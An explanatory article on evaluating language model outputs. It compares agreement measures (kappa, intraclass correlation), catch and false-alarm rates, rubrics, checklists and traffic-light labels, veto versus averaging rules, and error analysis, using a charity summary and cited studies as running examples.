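# How people can evaluate language model outputs: rubrics, checklists and traffic-light labels compared with other methods

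## When is a person's judgement of an output reliable?

Somebody usually has to decide whether a language model's output (the text, code or other work it produces) is good enough. This person, the judge, can score the output against a rubric (a set of criteria with described levels), answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions, give the output a red, amber or green label, pick the better of two versions, or mark individual errors. Other people then act on the judge's verdict.

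Take a charity with a forty-page funding agreement. A model has written a one-page summary, and a member of staff must decide whether the trustees can use it. She reads both documents and passes the summary. To call her verdict reliable could mean any of four things:

- A colleague who read the same documents would also pass the summary. This is agreement.
- She would pass it again next month, with the first reading forgotten. This is self-agreement.
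- The summary really is accurate and complete, so her verdict is correct. A method whose verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure has validity.
- The verdict helps the trustees to decide something, for instance whether to sign or to read the full agreement first.

Two people can easily agree on a judgement and both be wrong, as when two reviewers both miss that a summary omits a repayment clause. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a case from research on television. A UCLA team sorting programmes by violence pursued agreement among its labellers so intently that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

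People's verdicts can also be useful when they agree poorly with each other. In a case study, Kraus and Kroll helped a company choose between a lenient and a strict filter for questions to a chatbot. They took 50 questions on which the filters differed and asked 80 people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most answers still leaned towards yes, which was enough to settle on the strict filter.

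### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs that get the same verdict from both judges. Its weakness is luck. Two tossed coins match half the time, and two judges who wave nearly everything through will match far more often than that. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

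Expected agreement is how often two judges would agree by chance, given how often each passes and fails outputs. If each judge passes 90% of outputs, by chance they would both pass the same output 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

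Here are two batches of 100 outputs. The judges agree on 90 in each.

| | Most outputs pass | Half of the outputs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both judges fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only judge A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only judge B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the left-hand batch, chance accounts for 82 points of agreement, so the judges could gain at most 18 more, and they gained 8. In the right-hand batch, they gained 40 out of a possible 50. Agreement looks weak when nearly every output is good because there is little room to do better than chance.

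The effect is just as large in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged each dog fit or unfit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but almost all of those verdicts were "fit", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the figures so that about half the agreed verdicts were "fit" and half "unfit", but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

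Some researchers conclude that kappa is unsuitable for lopsided data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade outputs, leaves it out for this reason and reports alternatives. One of them is twice the observed agreement minus 1. That gives 0.80 for both batches in the table, which removes the odd result but hides how often the judges disagreed about failures. In the left-hand batch, each judge failed ten outputs, but only five of these were the same. Agreement is 94% on passes and 50% on failures. For the dogs it was 94% on "fit" and 22% on "unfit". Anyone whose job is to keep bad summaries away from the trustees needs the second figure in each pair. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting both figures alongside kappa, which seems better than choosing a single coefficient.

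Percentage agreement also misleads when questions have different numbers of possible answers. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), several people answered a fixed set of questions about research papers. Their agreement was 81% on the yes-or-no questions and 69% on the multiple-choice ones, but the kappas were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.52, because fewer matches come from luck when there are more options.

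No single agreement coefficient shows how serious raters' disagreements are. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide. Their chance-corrected agreement was fairly high, at 0.77, but the most common split, 63 of 229 disagreements, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

### Agreement on scores

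In its basic form, kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as just as large a disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. For numerical scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the judges or error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives an example in which real differences contribute a variance of 9.6 and error contributes 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li treat values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent, though they add that no standard threshold exists.

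Like kappa, the ICC depends on which outputs are in the batch. If twenty summaries are all about equally good, the coefficient will be low however careful the judges are, because there is little real variation to detect.

The ICC also comes in different forms, and a reader needs to know which one a study used. Suppose one judge always scores a point below her colleague. The "consistency" form ignores that gap, because the two rank the outputs identically. The "absolute agreement" form counts it. The gap hardly matters for choosing the best of five summaries, but with a pass mark of 4 it affects which summaries pass. The ICC can also measure the reliability of either a single judge or the average of several. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained people rated one-sentence interpretations that models had written of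 interview excerpts. The ICC was 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. The higher figure would overstate reliability in a workplace where one person checks each output.

### The same judge, later

Most studies assume without checking that a judge would repeat her own verdict. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Consistency is Key* by having 16 online workers label the same 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence followed from another. On average, the workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier labellers disagreed, so easier texts would probably give higher figures. Even so, much of the apparent disagreement between two people may come from each person's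 own inconsistency.

There is less evidence on model outputs. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers compared chatbots' advice on a form of back and leg pain with clinical guidelines. For ChatGPT-4o's answers, the reviewers agreed more with their own repeat ratings (kappas of 0.79 and 0.70) than with each other (0.54). For Gemini's answers, they agreed more with each other than with themselves. The study used nine clinical questions, so the margin of error is wide.

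Reliability may also depend on what the judge has to decide. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Because the result comes from a single reader, it is only weak evidence that people may be more consistent about where something happens in a text than about what to call it.

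Self-agreement is easy to mistake for quality, especially when the judge is a machine. A judge that always picked the answer on the left would agree with itself perfectly, however good or bad the answers were. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions, reports an ICC of 0.20 for a single human expert and 0.85 for GPT-5.5. The human figure measures agreement between different experts, while the GPT-5.5 figure measures one model's agreement with itself over three runs, so comparing them doesn't show whether people or machines are more reliable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI systems as judges of outputs and found two that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. When each pair appears in both orders, the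 answer in first position should win half the time. With one of these two models, Qwen 3 8B, the first position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from half.

### Correct verdicts: catches and false alarms

To find out whether verdicts are correct, one needs something to compare them with. For the charity's summary that is the agreement itself, read slowly by somebody who knows contracts. Two rates then describe the judge. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she wrongly rejects. Suppose 100 summaries contain 20 with a serious flaw:

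| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed summaries | 16 | 4 | Catch rate 80% |
| 80 sound summaries | 8 | 72 | False-alarm rate 10% |

The reviewer judges 88 of 100 summaries correctly. Someone who accepted every summary without reading it would be right about 80 of them but would miss all 20 faulty ones, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether a person's judgement is reliable.

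The two rates tend to rise together, because a stricter judge rejects more good and bad outputs alike. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models assess research proposals that experts had already judged. With a standard instruction, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and raised no false alarms. With a harsher instruction, it caught 55.6% but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Which instruction is better depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For the charity's summary, a false alarm means an hour of rereading, while a miss could lose the charity its grant.

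The reliability of a judgement also depends on how common flaws are. If only 5 summaries in 100 are flawed, the judge in the table will catch 4 of them and wrongly reject 9 or 10 sound ones. Most of her rejections will then be mistaken, even though her skill is the same.

The same arithmetic explains low kappas. If two judges both have these rates and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 75% of outputs when half are flawed, and kappa is about 0.5. When 5% are flawed, they agree on 81%, but kappa is only about 0.2. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots this relation for judges of fixed skill and finds that the drop becomes evident once one category exceeds about 60% of the items. So when most outputs are good, low kappa and high percent agreement are both weak evidence of how skilled the judges are. Testing the judges on a batch with many known flaws is more informative.

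Careful studies check separately whether raters agree with each other and whether their scores are correct. For *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters scored each output. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, and on a sample of 210 outputs their scores matched a more expert team's 91% of the time on average. The expert team's scores are also human judgements. "Correct" is a stronger claim when a document or a calculation can settle the question than it is for tone or clarity, where the best available reference is what well-informed people think.

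### What disagreement means

Suppose the colleague fails the charity's summary after all. The instruction may have been vague, because "is this good enough?" doesn't specify whether the trustees will sign on the basis of the summary or only use it to prepare for a meeting. One of the two may have skimmed the page with the repayment clause. Or both may have read closely but want different things, because one thinks trustees should see every risk and the other thinks a summary that lists every risk is useless.

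A vague instruction and a careless judge are faults of the method. The instruction can be rewritten, and the judge can be trained, tested and, if necessary, replaced. Differences of values come from the judges themselves, so rewording the instruction will not remove them. An organisation can decide whose view counts or record the split, but forcing agreement would repeat the mistake of the television study. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" for such cases because the word implies that the views cannot all be valid.

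Differences of taste seem to be common when people judge model outputs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections in which several people had compared the same pair of outputs, and sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause. Length was a factor in 38% of the cases in one collection and 44% in the other. Mistakes in the outputs, which some judges miss or take less seriously, were a factor in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve things like length, complexity or an unclear request, and that most reflect individual preference. That probably goes slightly beyond the evidence, because an unclear request, a factor in about a fifth of the cases, is closer to a vague instruction than to a difference of taste. The sorting also depended on the researchers' own judgement, and they agreed with each other with a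 kappa of just under 0.6.

It is hard to tell why judges disagree from agreement figures alone. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed checking whether judges who differ from each other repeat their own verdicts. If they do, the cause is probably a difference of perspective. If they don't, the item is ambiguous or the work is poor. Their experiment did not support this. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they agreed poorly with each other, and their labels had no significant relation to the pattern of agreement. Kraus and Kroll recommend a more dependable method, which is to run a small pilot, examine the disagreements and ask whether a clearer instruction would have prevented them.

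### Why people still judge

The 21 model judges that Norman and colleagues tested cost only 15 cents to 5 dollars per million tokens of input, which is the length of several long books. People are still needed because their verdicts are the standard for checking model judges. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems for robots respond to hazards, two experts scored the responses independently and settled their differences, and GPT-5 and other model judges were then assessed by how well they matched that consensus. Without human ratings, a model judge's failures can go unnoticed. In Han and colleagues' study, the model judge gave 59 of 60 interpretations the top mark for coherence, but human ratings of the same 60 varied, which showed that the model's coherence marks did not separate good interpretations from weak ones.

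## How do rubrics, checklists and traffic-light labels work?

A judge who has read an output closely still has to turn what she noticed into a verdict. Rubrics, checklists and traffic-light labels are ways to do this, and all have the same five parts. The judge considers the output on several criteria and picks one of a fixed set of responses for each. Weights may make some criteria count more than others. An aggregation rule combines the responses into one verdict, which leads to an action, such as sending the output back for correction.

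| | Rubric | Checklist | Traffic-light label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A few broad qualities, such as accuracy | Narrow requirements, such as "Is every dose correct?" | Often warning signs, such as a wrong dose |
| Responses | Described levels, often 1 to 5 | Yes or no | Red, amber or green |
| Weights | Common | Less common | Rare, but some signs give red on their own |
| Aggregation rule | Weighted average | Number of yeses, or every check must pass | Often the worst colour wins |
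| Action | Rank the outputs, or accept those above a pass mark | Accept, or correct the points marked "no" | Use, check further or stop |

These are typical forms, and many real schemes mix them. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't, much like a checklist, but its scoring is closer to a rubric because each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the highest possible number of positive points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An answer that earns 16 of 20 possible points but also contains harmful advice worth −8 scores 8 out of 20, or 40%.

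### The case for each scheme

Rubrics suit work that can be partly right. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI systems that edit PowerPoint slides, gives some credit to an attempt that added a required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place. Separate scores also show what needs improving. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 123 financial research questions and used a model to mark the answers. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each earned about 81% of the points overall, but on the criteria about sources GLM-5.3 earned 79% and Kimi K3 earned 71%.

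The advantage of a checklist is that other people can audit the judge's answers. If a judge answers "no" to "Is every dose correct?", a colleague can check the patient's record to see whether that was right. This works only if each item asks about one thing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a bad item, which is worth ten points and asks for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". A score of 6 doesn't show which of these qualities was missing.

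Colours are quick to read and can be tied directly to actions, so the reader doesn't have to work out what a numerical score implies. The UK Oncology Nursing Society (UKONS) has a tool for nurses who answer telephone calls from cancer patients, the *Oncology/Haemato-Oncology Triage Line Triage Assessment Tool*, in which each symptom gets a colour. If all are green, the nurse gives self-care advice. One amber means a review within 24 hours, two or more ambers count as red, and red means a face-to-face assessment as soon as possible.

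A colour label only helps if people act on it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which a model had raised a red alert about a clinician's notes. The panel judged the model's output at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, but the clinicians followed the model's advice fully in only 195 and not at all in 232.

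### What a colour stands for

A red label beside a chatbot's answer could mean that someone read the answer and found it dangerous, that the model's confidence in it was low, or that nobody should rely on a model for this kind of task.

Some traffic-light labels record a reviewer's verdict on an output, while others show the model's confidence in it. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* used verdict labels without the colours. Two senior specialists labelled each treatment recommendation safe, potentially risky or harmful, without knowing which model had written it. A confidence label can appear before anyone has checked the answer, and it can show high confidence in a wrong answer. Experiments can test whether such labels help readers catch errors.

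Some labels rate the risk of a use before the model has written anything. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical uses of AI into three zones. Green uses, such as drafting patient leaflets or summarising a chart for a clinician to review, require ordinary professional oversight. Yellow uses, including diagnostic suggestions and medication summaries, require safeguards such as local testing and mandatory human review. Red uses, such as prescribing without a clinician, are off limits without formal evidence and governance. Because the framework rates uses rather than single outputs, a chart summary in the green zone can still contain a lethal mistake.

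*Evaluative Information Literacy Rubric for AI Tools*, by four librarians (Caico, Harris and colleagues, 2024), is for judging whether a tool suits a particular need, rather than for grading single outputs. Its columns are "Red Flag", "Use with Caution" and "Above Average", and its rows cover questions such as whether the tool's purpose fits and whether its sources really exist. The librarians left out points and totals because what is good enough depends on the person and the situation. Instead, the user notes how much each row matters. In their example, a librarian wants a tool that finds books whose titles readers have forgotten, and she treats citations as irrelevant because she only needs to know that the books exist.

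Even when a person colours a single output, the colour may describe what the output advises rather than how good it is. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues, 2026), three consultants used the UKONS categories to colour chatbots' replies to 20 invented patient cases. Red meant that the reply advised an urgent assessment the same day. A red reply was therefore correct for a patient with chest pain, and the researchers could judge quality only by comparing the reply's colour with the correct colour for the case. Anyone who sets up a colour scheme should write down what the colours describe, as well as what to do about each.

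### One wrong dose, three verdicts

Suppose a model summarises a patient's hospital stay for her family doctor. The summary is clear and complete, but it gives the dose of one drug as 50 mg where the record has 5 mg. The judge notices the error.

She first uses a rubric that weights accuracy at 50%, completeness at 30% and clarity at 20%. She gives the summary 2 for accuracy and 5 for each of the others:

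0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5 out of 5

Then she uses a checklist of ten questions, and the summary passes nine, which sounds even better. Finally, she applies a traffic-light rule that labels a summary red if it contains any error that could seriously harm the patient. This summary contains one, so she labels it red.

She has read the same summary and found the same mistake each time. Only the rule for combining her answers has changed, and any of the schemes could have produced the opposite verdict:

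| Scheme | Her answers | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 2, 5, 5 | Average of at least 3.5: pass | No score below 3: fail |
| Checklist | Nine yes, one no | At least 80% yes: pass | Every check must pass: fail |
| Traffic light | Red, green, green | Most common colour: green | Worst colour: red |

Keeping sensible weights and adding a rule that a dangerous error fails the summary is simpler than giving accuracy a heavier weight. If the pass mark is 3, accuracy needs more than two-thirds of the total weight before an accuracy score of 2 can fail an otherwise perfect summary. Completeness and clarity would then hardly count, even for summaries with no dangerous errors.

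Model outputs can score well on a rubric and still raise red flags. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026) asked two dietitians to assess diet plans that models had written for women with a hormonal disorder. The dietitians scored each plan on a ten-item rubric and separately checked it for eight red flags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best rubric scores, with a median of 92.5 out of 100, but five of its six plans had at least one red flag. Most of the flags were for an unusual share of fat, which the researchers treat as a reason for professional review and not as proof of harm.

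The number of red flags also depended on how the researchers combined the two dietitians' answers. They counted a flag only if both dietitians had raised it. If one dietitian had been enough, Claude's total would have risen from seven to ten, and all six of its plans would have had a flag.

### Averages and vetoes

Most rules for combining scores either average them, so that strengths make up for weaknesses, or include a veto, so that one failure decides the verdict. Averaging makes sense when the qualities compensate for each other, as when a slightly wordy summary is unusually complete. A veto is better for failures that other strengths can't offset, such as recommending ten times the correct dose of a drug in an otherwise clear answer.

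A veto can be limited to serious faults. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems in online medical consultations, a system fails the whole consultation if it receives one "unacceptable" label for a clinical decision. It may still pass if it omits a non-urgent referral, but not if it omits an emergency one.

Some schemes combine the two kinds of rule. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on everyday digital work, requires an overall score of at least 85% and no component below 3 out of 5. Dropping the minimum for each component would raise the pass rate only from 31.7% to 32.1%, because 85% corresponds to an average of 4.25, and work that good rarely has a very weak component. The minimum would matter for the medical summary if accuracy had only 20% of the weight. The summary would then average 4.4, which meets the overall requirement, but it would still fail because accuracy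 is below the minimum.

The choice between an average and a veto can also change which of two systems looks better. Wang and colleagues applied both kinds of rule to the same yes-or-no judgments. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash scored almost the same on weighted points, at 76.8% and 76.6%. When an answer had to meet every criterion, Gemini passed 44.7% of the questions and GLM passed 56.9%, because Gemini's errors were spread over more questions. The top system changed too. Claude Opus 5 led on weighted points, and GPT-5.6-Sol led on answers that met every criterion. This second result is less certain because six of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers and one of Claude's were missing and counted as zero. Without the missing answers, GPT-5.6-Sol would lead under both rules.

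The pass rule can matter just as much with human assessors. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) examines a 48-item yes-or-no checklist for physiotherapy students who were learning to move patients in bed. The researchers set pass marks using several standard methods and applied them to the records of 92 earlier students. Of these students, 91 would have passed at the lowest mark (67.8%) and 56 at the highest (86.1%).

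Assessors had also given 85 students an overall pass or fail verdict. These verdicts were related to the students' scores on the 14 items essential to patient safety, and the total score added no statistically significant information. Only 12 students failed, so the strength of the link is uncertain. Still, the assessors seem to have used something like a safety veto in their heads, which a simple count of yeses would not have captured.

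The exact weights probably matter less than the choice between an average and a veto. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had model judges decide which of two answers was better. They kept the criteria fixed and tried four ways of weighting and grouping them, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. All four averaged the results without a veto, and choosing the better of two answers requires no pass mark, so the result doesn't show that the scoring method matters little when someone has to decide whether one output is safe to use.

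Vetoes also have drawbacks. *PPT-Eval* rejects an earlier test's rule that any failed critical item gives a score of zero, because this often denies credit for real progress. False alarms are a more serious problem. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has a traffic-light system for sick children that rates a child red if any sign is red, and amber if any sign is amber and none is red. *Accuracy of the NICE traffic light system in children* (Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the records of 6,703 children who had seen a family doctor. Only 5.7% were rated green, although just 17 children, or 0.3%, went into hospital with a serious illness within a week.

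All 17 were labelled red or amber, but so were 94% of the other children. Only ten of the 17 were labelled red. One sign, an impaired response to social cues, accounted for 97% of the amber labels and 61% of the red ones. The researchers assigned the colours afterwards and could not match every sign to the records, so doctors using the system in person might have got different results. But in any scheme where a single sign can decide the label, one poorly chosen sign can make the labels unreliable.

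### How the content of a checklist sets its strictness

The same thing can happen to a checklist in which every check must pass. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this in detail in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. Their judges were three versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

The researchers invented 12 cloud-computing systems with known security weaknesses, along with reports on them. In the first experiment, 24 reports were correct and 48 had one flaw, such as a missed weakness or an invented one. Six checks written by hand for each system passed 96% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one. Twelve checks written by Claude Opus also caught every flawed report, but they passed only 4% of the correct ones.

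The pass rate for correct reports ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the set of checks. Using another Claude model as the judge, or presenting the same checks in another layout, usually changed the pass rate by only a few percentage points. Nearly all wrongful rejections came from checks for something the task didn't require. For example, one check was whether the report recommended switching off anonymous access, but reports only had to describe the weaknesses.

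Having no checklist caused the opposite problem. When the models were asked only whether a report was correct, with no instruction to check for completeness, they passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a weakness.

A general 1-to-5 scale made the choice of judge matter much more. When only top marks counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Claude Opus passed 79%.

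#### Why ten reasonable checks can reject good work

Suppose that each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of sound outputs. Each check looks harmless. If the errors are independent, however, the share of sound outputs that pass all ten is

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, the share of good outputs that pass all ten can range from 50%, when no two checks fail the same output, to 95%, when they all fail the same ones. In the security experiment, multiplying the pass rates of the separate checks gave a result within two percentage points of the actual share that passed every check.

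Allowing one "no" raises the pass rate for sound outputs from 60% to 91% in the example with ten independent checks. When Asgari and colleagues made this change to a checklist that Claude had drafted, the pass rate for correct reports rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. The rate had stayed at 5.6% after Claude reworded the checks in three earlier rounds.

But allowing one "no" would also let the summary with the wrong dose through. In the answers that the researchers publish for one of their invented systems, the hand-written checklist caught five of six flawed reports, but four of those five failed only one check and would have passed if one "no" were allowed. A better rule is to tolerate failures on less important checks but reject any output that fails a check for a dangerous error.

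#### Checks against human labels

The researchers repeated the experiment with RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and news summaries in which people had marked claims that the sources did not support. They used 80 faithful outputs and 80 with at least one unsupported claim. A Claude model judged them either freely or with a general checklist:

| Method | Faithful outputs passed | Flawed outputs caught |
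|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 81% | 88% |
| 3 checks | 78% | 93% |
| 6 checks | 56% | 96% |
| 10 checks | 41% | 95% |

The three-item checklist did about as well as the free-form verdict. The longer checklists rejected many more good outputs and caught only a few more bad ones. For example, one question was why Oracle had two chief executives. The sources reported that the founder had stepped down and named two successors. The human annotators accepted an answer that gave this as the reason, but it failed a check for inferences that go beyond the source.

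Layout did matter here. When the model read the same ten requirements as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful outputs. The researchers' explanation is that a judge giving an overall verdict can pass an output despite a borderline inference, but when every check must pass, one such inference is enough to fail it.

The number of checks doesn't fully explain the results either. On a third collection, made up of conversation summaries, when ten checks replaced a free-form verdict, the share of sound summaries accepted fell by 14 percentage points and the share of flawed ones caught rose by 8. These checks rarely required anything that a sound summary lacked.

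#### Why a good accuracy figure can hide a useless checklist

People often test a checklist by planting errors in outputs and counting how often its verdicts are right. Most outputs in such a test are flawed, so a checklist that rejects nearly everything looks accurate. The checklist that Claude drafted caught 98.6% of the flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. On the same reports, the hand-written checklist caught 83.3% of the flawed ones and passed 97.2% of the correct ones. If 90% of the reports in a test were flawed, Claude's checklist would be right 89% of the time and the hand-written one 85%. If half were flawed, the figures would be 52% and 90% respectively.

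#### What happened when models revised the checks

Asking a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a good checklist can make it worse. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus do this for four rounds, starting with hand-written checks. It kept adding demands, especially for advice on fixing the weaknesses, and the pass rate for correct reports fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another.

Checklists could also become too lenient. To improve Claude's draft, the researchers had shown Claude Opus a set of 36 reports labelled with the right verdicts, which raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to over 80%. The improved version included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. In later rounds without labelled reports, Opus deleted this question almost everywhere, in one case calling it vague. The checklist then caught 25% of unexpected omissions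 in one run and 8% in the other, down from 100%.

Letting Claude write its own test cases didn't reveal the fault, because it wrote the test reports to the same mistaken standard as the checks. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of the 72 test reports, but the checklist still rejected 94% of the correct reports.

To see what was lost in the revisions, the researchers divided responsibility for each rejected report equally among the checks it failed. If a report failed two checks, each got half the credit if the report was flawed, or half the blame if it was correct. A check had a "unique catch" if it was the only one to stop a flawed report. Of 186 checks that the models deleted, 78 had a unique catch and only two carried any blame.

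The most reliable safeguard limited how the model could revise the checks. It blocked new checks that rejected correct reports, kept any check that caught problems the others missed, and prevented changes to checks that came from people or labelled examples. With these limits, nine out of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality. Letting the model only delete or merge checks was also safe in the security experiment, but it made the checks reject some sound conversation summaries.

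### What carries over to human judges

The same arithmetic applies whether a person or a machine does the judging. A strict judge of either kind will look better on a test made up mostly of flawed outputs. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound outputs, between 50% and 95% of sound outputs will pass all ten. Where people fall in that range is less certain, because their errors may not be independent. A person who likes an output may answer "yes" to every check, which would bring the figure closer to 95%. The method of sharing out credit and blame also works for human answers, and can be done by hand for a short checklist.

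The checks need testing with people, who may apply them differently. The models tended to enforce every requirement literally. A security expert might do the same because her name is on the form, or she might overlook missing advice if the report did its job. The choice of judge hardly mattered among the Claude models, which gave the same answer to at least 97% of checks, but this finding is even less likely to hold for people than the literal enforcement. The two dietitians in the study by Çalık and colleagues agreed well on total scores (ICC 0.82), but they gave the same score only half the time on whether a plan suited the patient's metabolic profile (kappa 0.09).

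It is also unclear whether people would make their own checklists worse by revising them. An expert may know that readers don't need a particular detail, or she may add her own preferences as the models did. Either way, she can test the new version on outputs whose correct verdicts are known, including many good ones, before anyone relies on it.

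## Where should the criteria come from?

A checklist can catch only the failures its writer thought of. Suppose the charity's staff member writes one before reading any of the model's summaries. She will probably ask whether each summary is accurate, complete, clear and no longer than a page. She is unlikely to ask whether it confuses the funder's duties with the charity's, because a colleague who had read the agreement would rarely make that mistake.

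Reviewers who concentrate on each item in a ready-made list can also overlook problems outside it. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught over 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products, warn of this in their guide *AI Evals*. Their example is a customer-service system that passes refund requests to a person, as company policy requires. A reviewer may not realise how much this frustrates customers without reading several of the conversations.

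### Error analysis

The alternative is to read outputs first and derive the criteria from what goes wrong. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a method adapted from qualitative research:

1. Collect a varied sample of real outputs, with the requests that produced them.
2. Read each one and write a free note on whatever is wrong. The reader should know the subject.
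3. Group similar notes into failure types.
4. Count the failures of each type.
5. Write a pass-or-fail question for each type that matters.

They suggest a pool of about 100 outputs, and more if new types of failure keep appearing. A sample of 30 has a 21% chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of outputs, while a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of missing it. More than a third of samples of 100 will miss a failure that affects 1% of outputs, so rare but dangerous failures need a separate search.

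*CangjieBench* (2026), a test of how well models write code in a little-used programming language, gives an example of the grouping step. One researcher sorted 788 failed GPT-5 attempts by recurring pattern, then merged and split the groups until every large group had a label. This produced six failure types, and the researchers added a seventh for programs that ran out of time.

For the charity, suppose the member of staff reads summaries of 60 funding agreements. The figures are invented, and some summaries have more than one problem:

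| Failure type | Summaries | Typical note | Pass-or-fail question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained legal terms | 17 | "Trustees won't know what clawback means" | None yet |
| American spelling | 12 | "Program, not programme" | None |
| Missing repayment condition | 9 | "We repay if the project ends early" | Does the summary give every condition on which the charity must repay money? |
| Wrong date or amount | 4 | "First report is due in April, not June" | Does every date and amount match the agreement? |
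| Duty given to the wrong party | 3 | "We arrange the audit, not the funder" | Does the summary say correctly who must do what? |

She writes no questions about the two most common problems, unexplained legal terms and spelling. Nobody had told the model to explain legal terms, so she changes its instructions and waits to see whether the problem persists. The spelling does no harm. Her questions cover missing repayment conditions, which could cost the charity its grant, and confusion over duties, which is the failure she would not have predicted.

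Questions drawn from real mistakes are probably also less likely to add requirements the task doesn't have. Good security reports failed Claude's checklists because of such requirements.

A model can speed up the grouping, but it may hide important details. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who repeatedly complain about "lag". If a model files these complaints under "performance issues", the team may never learn that the product is slow. The guide recommends that a person write notes on 30 to 50 records before a model proposes groups, and then review the proposals.

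### Pass or fail, with a reason

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar prefer pass-or-fail verdicts to scores from 1 to 5. They argue that judges disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions, and that both problems waste time. To track gradual progress, they would replace a score for factual accuracy with separate questions about, say, five expected facts, and report how many the output includes.

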